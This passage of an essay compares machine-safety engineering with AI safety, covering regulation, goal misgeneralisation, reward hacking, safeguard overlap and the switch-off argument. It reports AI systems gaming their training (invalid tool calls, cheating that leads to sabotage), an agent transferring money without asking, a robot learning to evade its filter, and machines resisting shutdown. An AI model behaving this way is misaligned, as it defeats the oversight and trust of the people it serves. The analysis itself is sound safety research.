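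A plan can include updates that the software installs automatically and updates that differ between hospitals, so the FDA does not insist that the software stay frozen. The agency reviews the procedure for making changes, and the safety of each new version then depends on the tests in that procedure. If the tests include no scans from patients with a rare type of stroke, an update could make the software worse at finding that type and still pass.

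### Rules for aircraft and machinery

Aviation guidance is more restrictive. The March 2024 guidance on machine learning from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, covers only models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, which excludes online learning. It recommends strict version control, so that only tested and approved models go into service, and methods for detecting when conditions have moved away from the training data. Even with frozen models, EASA said it would at first accept learned components only for less critical functions, because some of the methods for showing that such components are safe were not yet available.

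In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a draft of the next edition for comment. The draft adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, since engineers can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before takeoff. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention online learning. These papers are guidance, but binding rules may follow. In a briefing for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on AI. The briefing also suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance once a system is in use.

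The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, sets rules for "self-evolving behaviour". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), these rules cover components that use machine learning to carry out a safety function and that wholly or partly change themselves, as well as machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must take part in assessing these because they fall within six high-risk categories. The regulation also requires that control systems keep self-evolving machines within their defined task and movement space, and that people can correct the machines at any time.

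Whether a system falls into the high-risk category depends on what its learning component is for. If the coffee robot braked using a camera system that kept learning to recognise people, it would need an outside assessment. If only the delivery policy kept learning, and a fixed contact check protected people, the robot would seem to fall outside the category, even though the delivery policy is the part that the wrong objective shapes.

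The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. Some guides still give the original text's date of 14 January, but IBF Solutions lists this among the dates the EU later corrected.

An amendment in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moves most of the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these requirements so that they apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

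The new requirements must reflect Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later operation. The EU therefore regulates self-evolving machines without banning them. However, manufacturers may have to work without the detailed AI requirements for at least part of the period between January 2027 and August 2028.

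### A wrong goal stays wrong

All these rules assume that testing can show whether a system is acceptable. Freezing the system after testing preserves everything it learned in training, including any mistakes the tests missed.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

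The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but on every training level, reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so training gave the agents no reason to prefer the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in new conditions keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. It can therefore happen even when the objective is correct. In another of their games, agents needed keys to open chests but were rewarded only for opening the chests. They had trained where keys were scarce, and when keys became plentiful, they went out of their way to collect more than they could use.

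An engineer who tested the CoinRun agent on 3,000 levels with the coin in its usual place would have found no problem. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often. This remedy requires designers to guess which coincidence in the training data will no longer hold after training, and the coin's position is easy to spot only in hindsight.

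MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues later found a related problem in a language model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave the model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat. It also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, although the training had not rewarded either behaviour. Further safety training with ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the harmful behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. A company that tested this model mainly by chatting with it and then stopped its learning would have preserved the fault. The experiment shows that such a fault can survive safety training, but it does not measure how often this happens in released models, because the setup made cheating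 unusually easy to learn.

### Adapting without new parameters

A frozen system can also pursue its objective in new ways by using what it reads. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking. They studied language models whose actions changed the world and whose later inputs included the results.

In one experiment, a model wrote Twitter posts to increase engagement. It received its earlier posts, with information about which were more engaging, and used them to write new ones. Over several rounds, the posts became more engaging and also more toxic, even though the model's parameters did not change. Pan and colleagues call this output refinement because the model keeps improving a piece of work.

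The other type, policy refinement, occurs when feedback leads the model to a different course of action. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the bank's software returns an insufficient-funds error. The agent may then transfer money from another account without asking. A test in which every tool works correctly would miss this problem, because the agent makes the transfer only after the first payment fails.

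Pan and colleagues used simulated users and tools, so they could not measure how often this happens in real services. Their results do show why a single question and answer is a poor test of an agent. The researchers recommend testing over more rounds of feedback and deliberately introducing errors and unusual events.

Stored memory extends the same process beyond one session. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that save records of past tasks and consult them later. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent finds in its records that refunds led to high ratings, and starts offering refunds that customers have not asked for. In a test, a coding agent went from refusing about 99 per cent of harmful requests to refusing about 54 per cent after it had built up a memory of its earlier work, although its underlying model had not changed.

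Engineers can limit this by clearing the system's memory each night, letting people review its notes before it uses them, or having it retrieve only fixed versions of documents. These restrictions also make memory much less useful. A coffee robot that forgets everything overnight has to ask the same person every morning whether they want oat milk. Many companies have chosen more useful memory with fewer restrictions. OpenAI, for example, has let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025.

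### The case against freezing

A frozen system repeats its errors until somebody installs a new version, whereas a person would normally be more careful after the first mistake. Suppose all 2,500 coffee robots share a fault that causes one spill in every 1,000 deliveries. If a corrected version takes 30 days to train, test and install, the robots will cause about 3,000 more spills in the meantime, even if the engineers understood the fault on the first day.

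Conditions also change after release. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that warned staff at the University of Michigan's hospital of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the system was raising false alarms. The software had not changed, but it had been tested on a different mix of patients.

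Such decline seems to be common. In *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from areas such as healthcare, transport and finance, then tested them on later data. Quality declined over time in 91 per cent of cases. These were prediction models rather than robots, and some declined much faster than others, so the figure does not show how long a particular frozen system will stay reliable.

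Rules can give companies another reason to leave an outdated system alone, since redesigning it may bring new duties. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Act's high-risk requirements generally apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

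These objections are strongest where errors are frequent and easy to recognise, as when a robot can detect at once that it has spilled coffee and learn from the spill. When harm is rare or appears only months later, a system that learns during use gets little information about it, while its objective keeps rewarding whatever raises the score.

### Systems that continue to learn

Researchers in continual learning try to let a model learn new things one after another without losing what it already knows. Catastrophic forgetting, which kept the Pong agents returning to their forbidden zone, is still a central difficulty. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured it by teaching a language model new facts and then testing it on general-knowledge questions it had previously answered well.

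| Method of teaching the new facts | Fall in the score on the old questions |
|---|---|
| Updating all parameters | 89% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters | 71% |
| Updating only the memory entries most specific to the new facts | 11% |

The model learned about the same amount with all three methods. The last one requires a network with a large bank of memory entries, only a few of which are active for any one question. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a method that does not need such a network. They show a model an example of a new skill, have it produce its own answers with that example in view, and train it to give similar answers without the example. The model forgot much less than it did with ordinary training on examples, and it learned several skills in succession.

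Less forgetting makes learning in use more practical and earlier abilities more likely to survive an update. But a score of this kind is an average over many questions, so an 11 per cent fall could include an answer that someone's safety depends on. These methods also do not correct the objective. A coffee robot that forgot nothing could still learn to hurry past people, and it would retain that behaviour.

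Recommender systems, which Russell used as an example of systems with a wrong objective, have for years kept learning while in use. *Monolith* (2022), by Liu, Zou and colleagues at TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes a recommender that trains on users' latest actions and copies many of the updated parameters to the live service within minutes.

A more recent example is the code editor Cursor. Its maker reported in September 2025 that its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that it trained new versions on which suggestions people accepted or rejected. Releasing a version and collecting data for the next one took one and a half to two hours. Each version is frozen while in use, but so briefly that retraining is almost the same as learning during use.

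In March 2026, the company described applying the method to Composer, its coding agent, with new versions as often as every five hours. It also reported reward hacking. The training process discarded any attempt in which the agent wrote an invalid tool call, so these attempts could not lower its score. The agent learned to write invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and the engineers then began counting those calls as failures. This supports LeCun's argument that people can correct an objective after release, but it also shows that an agent learning from real users can exploit a gap in the objective before the engineers notice it.

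Robots that learn from their work generally do so between releases. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that it had let robots attempt tasks such as making espresso while people stepped in to correct mistakes, then retrained the model on records of both. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots completed more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often. The company could test each retrained model before using it, which would have been impossible if the robots had updated themselves while working.

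### The coffee robot after the office moves its desks

The robot earns a point whenever it sets a full cup down on a table or desk. Every desk used to stand at the end of a corridor, and the robot learned a policy of driving to the end of the right corridor and putting the cup on the desk there. Suppose the office then moves a quarter of its desks over a weekend and puts a side table next to the coffee machine.

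The robot can no longer learn, so it still drives to where the desks used to be. Of its 40 deliveries a day, 10 now fail because it finds no desk and returns with the cup. If a new version takes six weeks, or 30 working days, 300 cups will go undelivered. Worse, someone may now sit where the robot used to cut a corner, and it will still cut that corner on every trip. The robot's 3,000 test deliveries do not cover the office as it is now. With a quarter of its deliveries untested, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 25 per cent.

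The robot that learns during use earns nothing for the failed deliveries, so its policy changes. After three days and 30 missed cups, it finds the new desks. But it also tries the side table, where a cup earns the same point as one at a desk. A normal delivery takes 12 minutes and a trip to the side table takes one, so in an eight-hour day the robot can earn 480 points instead of 40. Training reinforces the trips to the side table, and by Friday the table is full of undelivered coffee. The staff will notice that quickly, but they may not notice that the robot has also learned to save a few seconds by passing closer behind their chairs.

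Freezing the parameters does not completely rule out the trick with the side table. The frozen robot might still keep a record of where it earned points, which a language model reads to plan the next day's deliveries. One cup left on the table by accident could then be enough for the model to plan 480 more.

The engineers can use the failures to train a new version on many different layouts, awarding the point only when the person who ordered the coffee picks it up. With 25 test robots, they can make 3,000 deliveries in three days. Until the new version is ready, they can restrict the old one to the 30 daily deliveries whose desks and routes have not changed. Ten people have to fetch their own coffee, but the original tests still apply to the deliveries the robot makes.

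## Where the comparison with machine safety holds and where it fails

Engineers who want to limit an AI system, check its plans or freeze it are arguing that what protects people from a robot arm will also protect them from a machine with a wrong objective. That argument needs five premises:

1. Designers can list the hazards in advance.
2. Each safeguard works independently of the machine it guards and of the other safeguards.
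3. The machine does not seek out the situations in which a safeguard fails.
4. The machine can do harm only within known bounds.
5. People keep the safeguards in place.

The table shows how they apply to the robot arm that stacks boxes in a fenced cell, the coffee robot, and a general software agent that reads a company's email, runs code and spends money to do whatever tasks the staff give it.

| Premise | Robot arm | Coffee robot | General software agent |
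|---|---|---|---|
| Listed hazards | Largely true | True of collisions, doubtful for the rest | False, because nobody knows its future tasks |
| Independence | True if engineers follow the standards | Partly true | Often doubtful |
| No seeking out of failures | True | False while it trains or compares many plans | False in the same cases |
| Known bounds | True | True of its movements, false once it can send email | False with wide permissions |
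| Safeguards stay in place | Often false | Depends on the office | Depends on the company and its rivals |

### Hazards that nobody listed

The designer of the stacking cell can compile a nearly complete list of hazards from ISO's tables and reports of accidents with similar arms, because the arm does one job in one place. The coffee robot's designers can reuse much of that list for collisions and scalds, but it probably won't include the robot pestering people to drink a fourth cup.

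In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Russell argues that lists of what people care about always have gaps, because people write down only what they already discuss. No such list mentions the colour of the sky, he said, since nobody is thinking of changing it, but many people would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes.

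*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) identifies conditions under which a single omission from an AI's objective can lead to the loss of almost everything of value.

### What one omission can cost

The model describes the world with L attributes, such as speed of service or people's comfort. Each attribute is a number, and people's utility U rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a robot that keeps raising one attribute must eventually lower another. The designers give the robot an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot raises that objective as far as resources allow.

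Suppose the coffee robot delivers x cups an hour and y measures how comfortable people feel in the corridor. To deliver more cups, the robot has to drive faster and pass people more closely, which costs more comfort the faster it already drives:

y ≤ 10 − x²/10

People value both equally, so U = x + y, but the designers reward only x.

| Cups an hour (x) | Comfort (y) | People's utility (U) |
|---|---|---|
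| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The robot makes people better off until it delivers five cups an hour and worse off with every cup after that, but its reward increases with every row of the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with every incomplete objective of this kind if two conditions hold. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded) for every u. The example meets this condition because each extra cup reduces comfort by more than the last. If each cup reduced comfort by half a point, U would be 10 + x/2, and people would gain from every extra cup even though nobody had mentioned comfort to the robot.

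The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If comfort cannot drop below 0, the robot stops at ten cups an hour and people end up where they started. If it can drop to −30, they end up with a utility of −10. With a low enough floor, the robot can bring utility down to any given level or below.

A machine guard raises the floor, which is the lowest value an attribute can reach. For example, a speed limit of ten cups an hour keeps comfort at 0 or above, whatever the robot's reward. But a single omitted attribute without a high enough floor is enough to cause the loss, so the designers need a guard for every attribute they left out, including those they never thought of. The theorem therefore makes the engineers' first premise very important.

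The result concerns a robot that never stops optimising and does not predict how soon the loss begins. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* groups the result with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises. For instance, stopping the robot at five cups an hour would be ideal, but designers who measure only cups cannot tell when it has reached the best point to stop.

A small addition to an objective can also make it go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that earns a little reward for reaching a stage on the way to its goal. Suppose delivering a cup of coffee earns 100 points but is followed by 1,000 idle steps, while standing at the coffee machine, ready to deliver, earns 5 points a step. Delivering averages about 0.1 points a step, so the highest-scoring policy is to stand at the machine forever.

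### Keeping the rest of the world as it is

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for changes to the model that would prevent the loss. If the robot must keep every omitted attribute exactly as it found it, any increase in its reward also benefits people. With comfort held at 6, the coffee robot can deliver up to about 6.3 cups an hour. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of attributes.

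Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let people replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the robot ruins an attribute that the objective omits, for a tiny gain, before anyone can react. The safest choice is then to switch it off at once. They therefore added the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for one that earns reward.

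The designers can then reward whatever would benefit people most at the moment, let the robot improve it a little, and choose again. In the example, they would reward cups up to five an hour. Beyond that, the comfort the robot uses up is worth more than the extra cup, so they would have to change the reward or stop the robot. Utility rises at each step as long as people intervene often relative to how fast the robot changes the world. If the robot also leaves omitted attributes alone, repeated updates lead to the best state the world allows, but this result requires both sets of assumptions.

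This result supports LeCun's argument that people can correct an objective after release, but only if the robot does not hinder the people who adjust its objective. In Russell's switch-off problem, the optimal policy does hinder them.

### Three safeguards with one blind spot

In the stacking cell, the gate switch and the contacts that cut the power do not depend on the program that moves the arm. The coffee robot may have a separate computer for its brakes but use the same camera to steer and to detect people. In a software agent, the same language model may propose the tool calls and write the rules that restrict them.

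Failures of different safeguards can also be correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that if ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures always coincided, all ten would fail one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard.

Small overlaps matter too. Take three safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion on which the safeguard has to work. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

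0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three. The probability becomes

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.0005

or once in 2,000 demands, which is about 500 times as often. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails for different reasons. This holds for the three safeguards. If one is replaced with a cruder safeguard that fails once in ten demands but shares no cause of failure with the other two, all three fail together about once in 17,000 demands, roughly eight times less often than before.

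Limits, plan checks and freezing look like very different safeguards, but the same mistake could defeat all of them.

| Shared cause | Limits on actions | Plan checks | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of hazards that omits fire exits | No limit keeps the robot away from the exit | The specification lets it wait there | The tests before release ignore the exit |
| One faulty world model | The filter treats a dangerous state as safe | A harmful plan appears harmless | Tests in the same simulator miss the fault |
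| One dirty camera | The filter does not detect a person | The check assumes an empty corridor | The frozen policy cannot adapt to the dirt |
| One language model with a blind spot | It writes permissions that are too wide | It writes rules that miss the harm | Every copy keeps the blind spot |

In the first row, the overlap is far higher than 5 per cent because none of the three safeguards covers fire exits, so they all fail every time the robot parks in front of one.

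How much real safeguards overlap is uncertain. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven ways they could fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. But the techniques were mainly ways of training or designing an AI system to be safe. Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls on systems that may be unsafe, which they considered promising partly because they work so differently. Their analysis was also theoretical, so it provides no measured figure to replace the 5 per cent.

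### Failures that the machine finds

A performance level is a rate of dangerous failures per hour, and it describes the risk well when those failures are independent of the machine's objective. For example, the arm's program in the stacking cell is no more likely to send the arm towards a worker on the day a gate switch wears out than on any other day.

Suppose that low sunlight blinds the coffee robot's camera for one hour in a 40-hour week, and that the filter cannot detect people during that hour. A robot that tries to hurry past people at random times succeeds in one attempt out of 40. But if the robot trains behind this filter, only the attempts in that hour save it time and earn extra cups, so training reinforces only those. Eventually the robot hurries only when the sun is low, and nearly every attempt succeeds. The filter still works for 39 hours out of 40, but that figure no longer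 shows how safe the robot is.

The robot can get past its filter without foresight, just as the Road Runner agent got past its blocker. Freezing the policy before it is used with the filter keeps it from learning to evade the filter during training, but a search through many plans can still find one that gets through.

### How far the harm can spread

The fence around the stacking cell encloses everything the arm can hit. The coffee robot can't leave the building on its wheels, but it can email a supplier on another continent. A general agent can have effects wherever its credentials work and wherever people act on its messages.

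In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker argued that even a machine bent on power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people cooperated by giving it control over large parts of the engineered world. This is a fair reply to stories of instant world conquest, but a weaker one to concerns about smaller harms. People hand over credentials every day to get work done, and an agent with access to just one mailbox and one folder could leak a payroll.

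Designers can still keep this premise true by building narrow agents, such as one that can send only a fixed notice that someone's coffee is ready, but the premise fails for an agent built to do anything an employee might do.

### How often workers defeat guards

In ordinary factories, the weakest assumption behind machine safety is that people leave safeguards alone. Workers wedge gate switches, bridge their contacts or take guards off, and accident insurers in Germany have tried to find out how often this happens.

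Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, surveyed 940 people connected with metalworking firms, about two thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists. Respondents estimated that almost 37 per cent of safeguards had been defeated, permanently or temporarily. Reasons related to time, such as faster work, pressure to perform and higher output, made up 43 per cent of those they gave.

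Inspectors also completed detailed questionnaires about 202 machines with defeated safeguards. In about three quarters of the cases, defeating the safeguard had taken little effort. Many workers had defeated it for a single task, such as setting up the machine, but in more than two thirds of such cases the safeguard was still defeated when the machine returned to automatic operation. Inspectors rated the danger of the defeated safeguards at 4.23 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while operators rated it at 2.53.

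Recklessness only partly explains why people defeat machine safeguards. For 30 to 40 per cent of the machines whose safeguards were defeated for automatic operation or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the safeguards in place. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, Hofmann (2022) likewise attributes most defeated guards to protective designs that do not suit the work.

The newer figures are in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 from a survey of 839 people, most of them safety professionals. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of all machines (17.2 per cent temporarily and 10 per cent permanently). In wood and metal processing, the estimate was 39.6 per cent.

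These figures do not establish that the problem has shrunk since 2006. The older survey counted safeguards in one industry, the newer one counted machines in many, and both relied on estimates. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in the subject. Still, 57.3 per cent of the respondents thought workers defeated safeguards on fewer machines than ten years earlier.

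The type of safeguard made a large difference. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as interlocked gates, but only 14.9 per cent said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. Where managers tolerated the practice, the estimated share of affected machines was 33 per cent, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and respondents were twice as likely to report an accident caused by a defeated safeguard. Half of all respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard.

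### Why a company might loosen its own limits

The reasons factory workers gave apply almost unchanged to AI systems. If an AI office assistant asks for approval 60 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, its user loses half an hour. Letting the assistant approve its own requests may take one click in a settings menu.

Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, usually some of its performance. The more developers have to give up, the stronger their incentive to skip the safety measure. As an extreme case, they mention a rule against building AI more capable than what existed in 2010. The rule would be safe, but many developers would ignore it because better systems are worth so much.

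Limiting an agent also puts its developer at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. With the limits in SecureClaw, for example, an agent completes nine fewer tasks in every hundred, so a competitor without them can sell a more useful product. A manager whose coffee robot has stopped learning and keeps missing deliveries also has a good reason to let it learn again, and Cursor's maker already releases retrained models every few hours.

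The temptation to bypass safeguards is in some ways worse with AI agents than in a factory. A worker who wedges a gate switch usually stands next to the robot arm, but someone who widens an agent's permissions may never meet anyone it harms. A software company can also loosen a default setting for all its customers overnight, whereas a worker defeats one guard at a time.

Software also has an advantage, because it can record every change to an agent's permissions and undo temporary ones automatically. In DGUV's survey, 72.4 per cent of respondents chose "intelligent" safeguards, which include controls that detect a defeated guard, as a way to stop people defeating guards. More respondents chose this than any other measure. The low figure for light barriers suggests another approach, making safeguards that barely inconvenience their users. Progent comes close to that in tests, where its rules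 for tool calls cut successful attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks.

### Do safeguards develop with the technology?

Pinker and LeCun expect engineers to learn from mistakes, so their case does not depend on a perfect list of hazards. LeCun's five replies rely mainly on people's ability to correct the machine and on physical limits to its power.

Pinker also noted that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve rules and designs. He expects similar safety improvements in AI, which developers build in small steps, test before use and keep adjusting.

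That record is strong evidence that people can make dangerous machines much safer, even though workers often defeat the guards. But the improvement came from learning from accidents, which works only when people can see, count and survive many of them. That method suits harms like spilled coffee, but not harms that take years to appear or that nobody could recover from.

Pinker also disputes that an intelligent machine would ever work against its safeguards. He considers choosing actions that satisfy conflicting goals part of intelligence, so by his definition a machine that floods a town to maintain a reservoir's water level is stupid. Russell replied in the Future of Life Institute podcast that this only redefines "intelligence". He said that a system with a thousand goals still has to combine them into one ranking of possible futures, and that if the ranking leaves something out, the system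 will tend to push it to an extreme. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem makes this claim precise under certain conditions. Pinker's definition doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only that the system be good at raising its objective.

Russell noted that Intel tested its Pentium chip's arithmetic on billions of examples but missed a fault that made some results wrong. Testing an AI system that acts in the world is harder, because the tests would have to cover how the world responds.

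Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that people could no more rely on switching off a superintelligent machine than they could beat the Go program AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. The machine would have foreseen the move and would treat the safeguard as an obstacle like any other, because it cannot reach its objective once it is off.

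If that is right, the premise that machines do not seek out failures is wrong. A machine that plans around its safeguards can also look for a weakness common to all of them, which makes their failures less independent, and can persuade people to remove them. But the argument assumes that the machine has a model of its own safeguards and can take actions that affect them, and neither is true of a robot arm. The coffee robot can learn to get past a filter without such a model, but only through gaps it happens to come across.

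Pinker answered that if the world is too complex for engineers to foresee everything a machine might do, it is also too complex for the machine to foresee everything they might do. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine would defeat every countermeasure at the first attempt. It is less reassuring about ordinary gaps in the safeguards, because a machine has to find only one gap that the designers failed to close.

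The two sides disagree less about what will happen than about how to make AI safe. Russell said in the same conversation that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and strong restrictions on further development if nobody could solve the problem. But he insisted that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how a design can fail, and he thinks the flaw in this design is the fixed objective. He would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want, though he admits that these could fail too, for example by changing people's preferences.

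### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a different objection to the comparison, which also applies to conventional machines. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents happen without any component failing, through interactions between components that each do what their designers specified.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the software shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air because it treated a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs as contact with the ground. Engineers knew the legs would produce this signal. More reliable legs or a second copy of the same software would not have prevented this.

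Leveson therefore disputes that independent safeguards with low failure rates together make a system safe. She treats safety as a problem of control and asks how each command could lead to harm, depending on the context. Her method distinguishes four ways this can happen, shown here for the coffee robot's command to brake.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The robot does not brake when it should | It drives into someone |
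| It brakes when braking causes harm | It stops in a doorway as people leave a fire |
| It brakes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It stops after reaching the person |
| It brakes for too short or too long a time | It stays in front of the fire exit |

A reliability figure for the brakes helps with the first row and part of the third, but not with the second and fourth, where the brakes work perfectly. The CaMeL agents that leaked the job applicants' data are a similar case, because the harm came from how one agent treated another's message.

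Her approach changes where people look, because they start from the harm and work back through everything that could contribute to it. They still have to list the hazards, so somebody has to think of the fire exit. The method also produces no failure rate to compare with a target.

Leveson's view of the system includes managers, regulators and commercial pressure, which can move it towards danger over the years without any single reckless decision. She would count the supervisor who knows about the wedged gate switch as part of the machine's control system. In the coffee robot's office, whenever the staff wanted faster deliveries, it would have to be someone's job to ask where the faster robot would wait.
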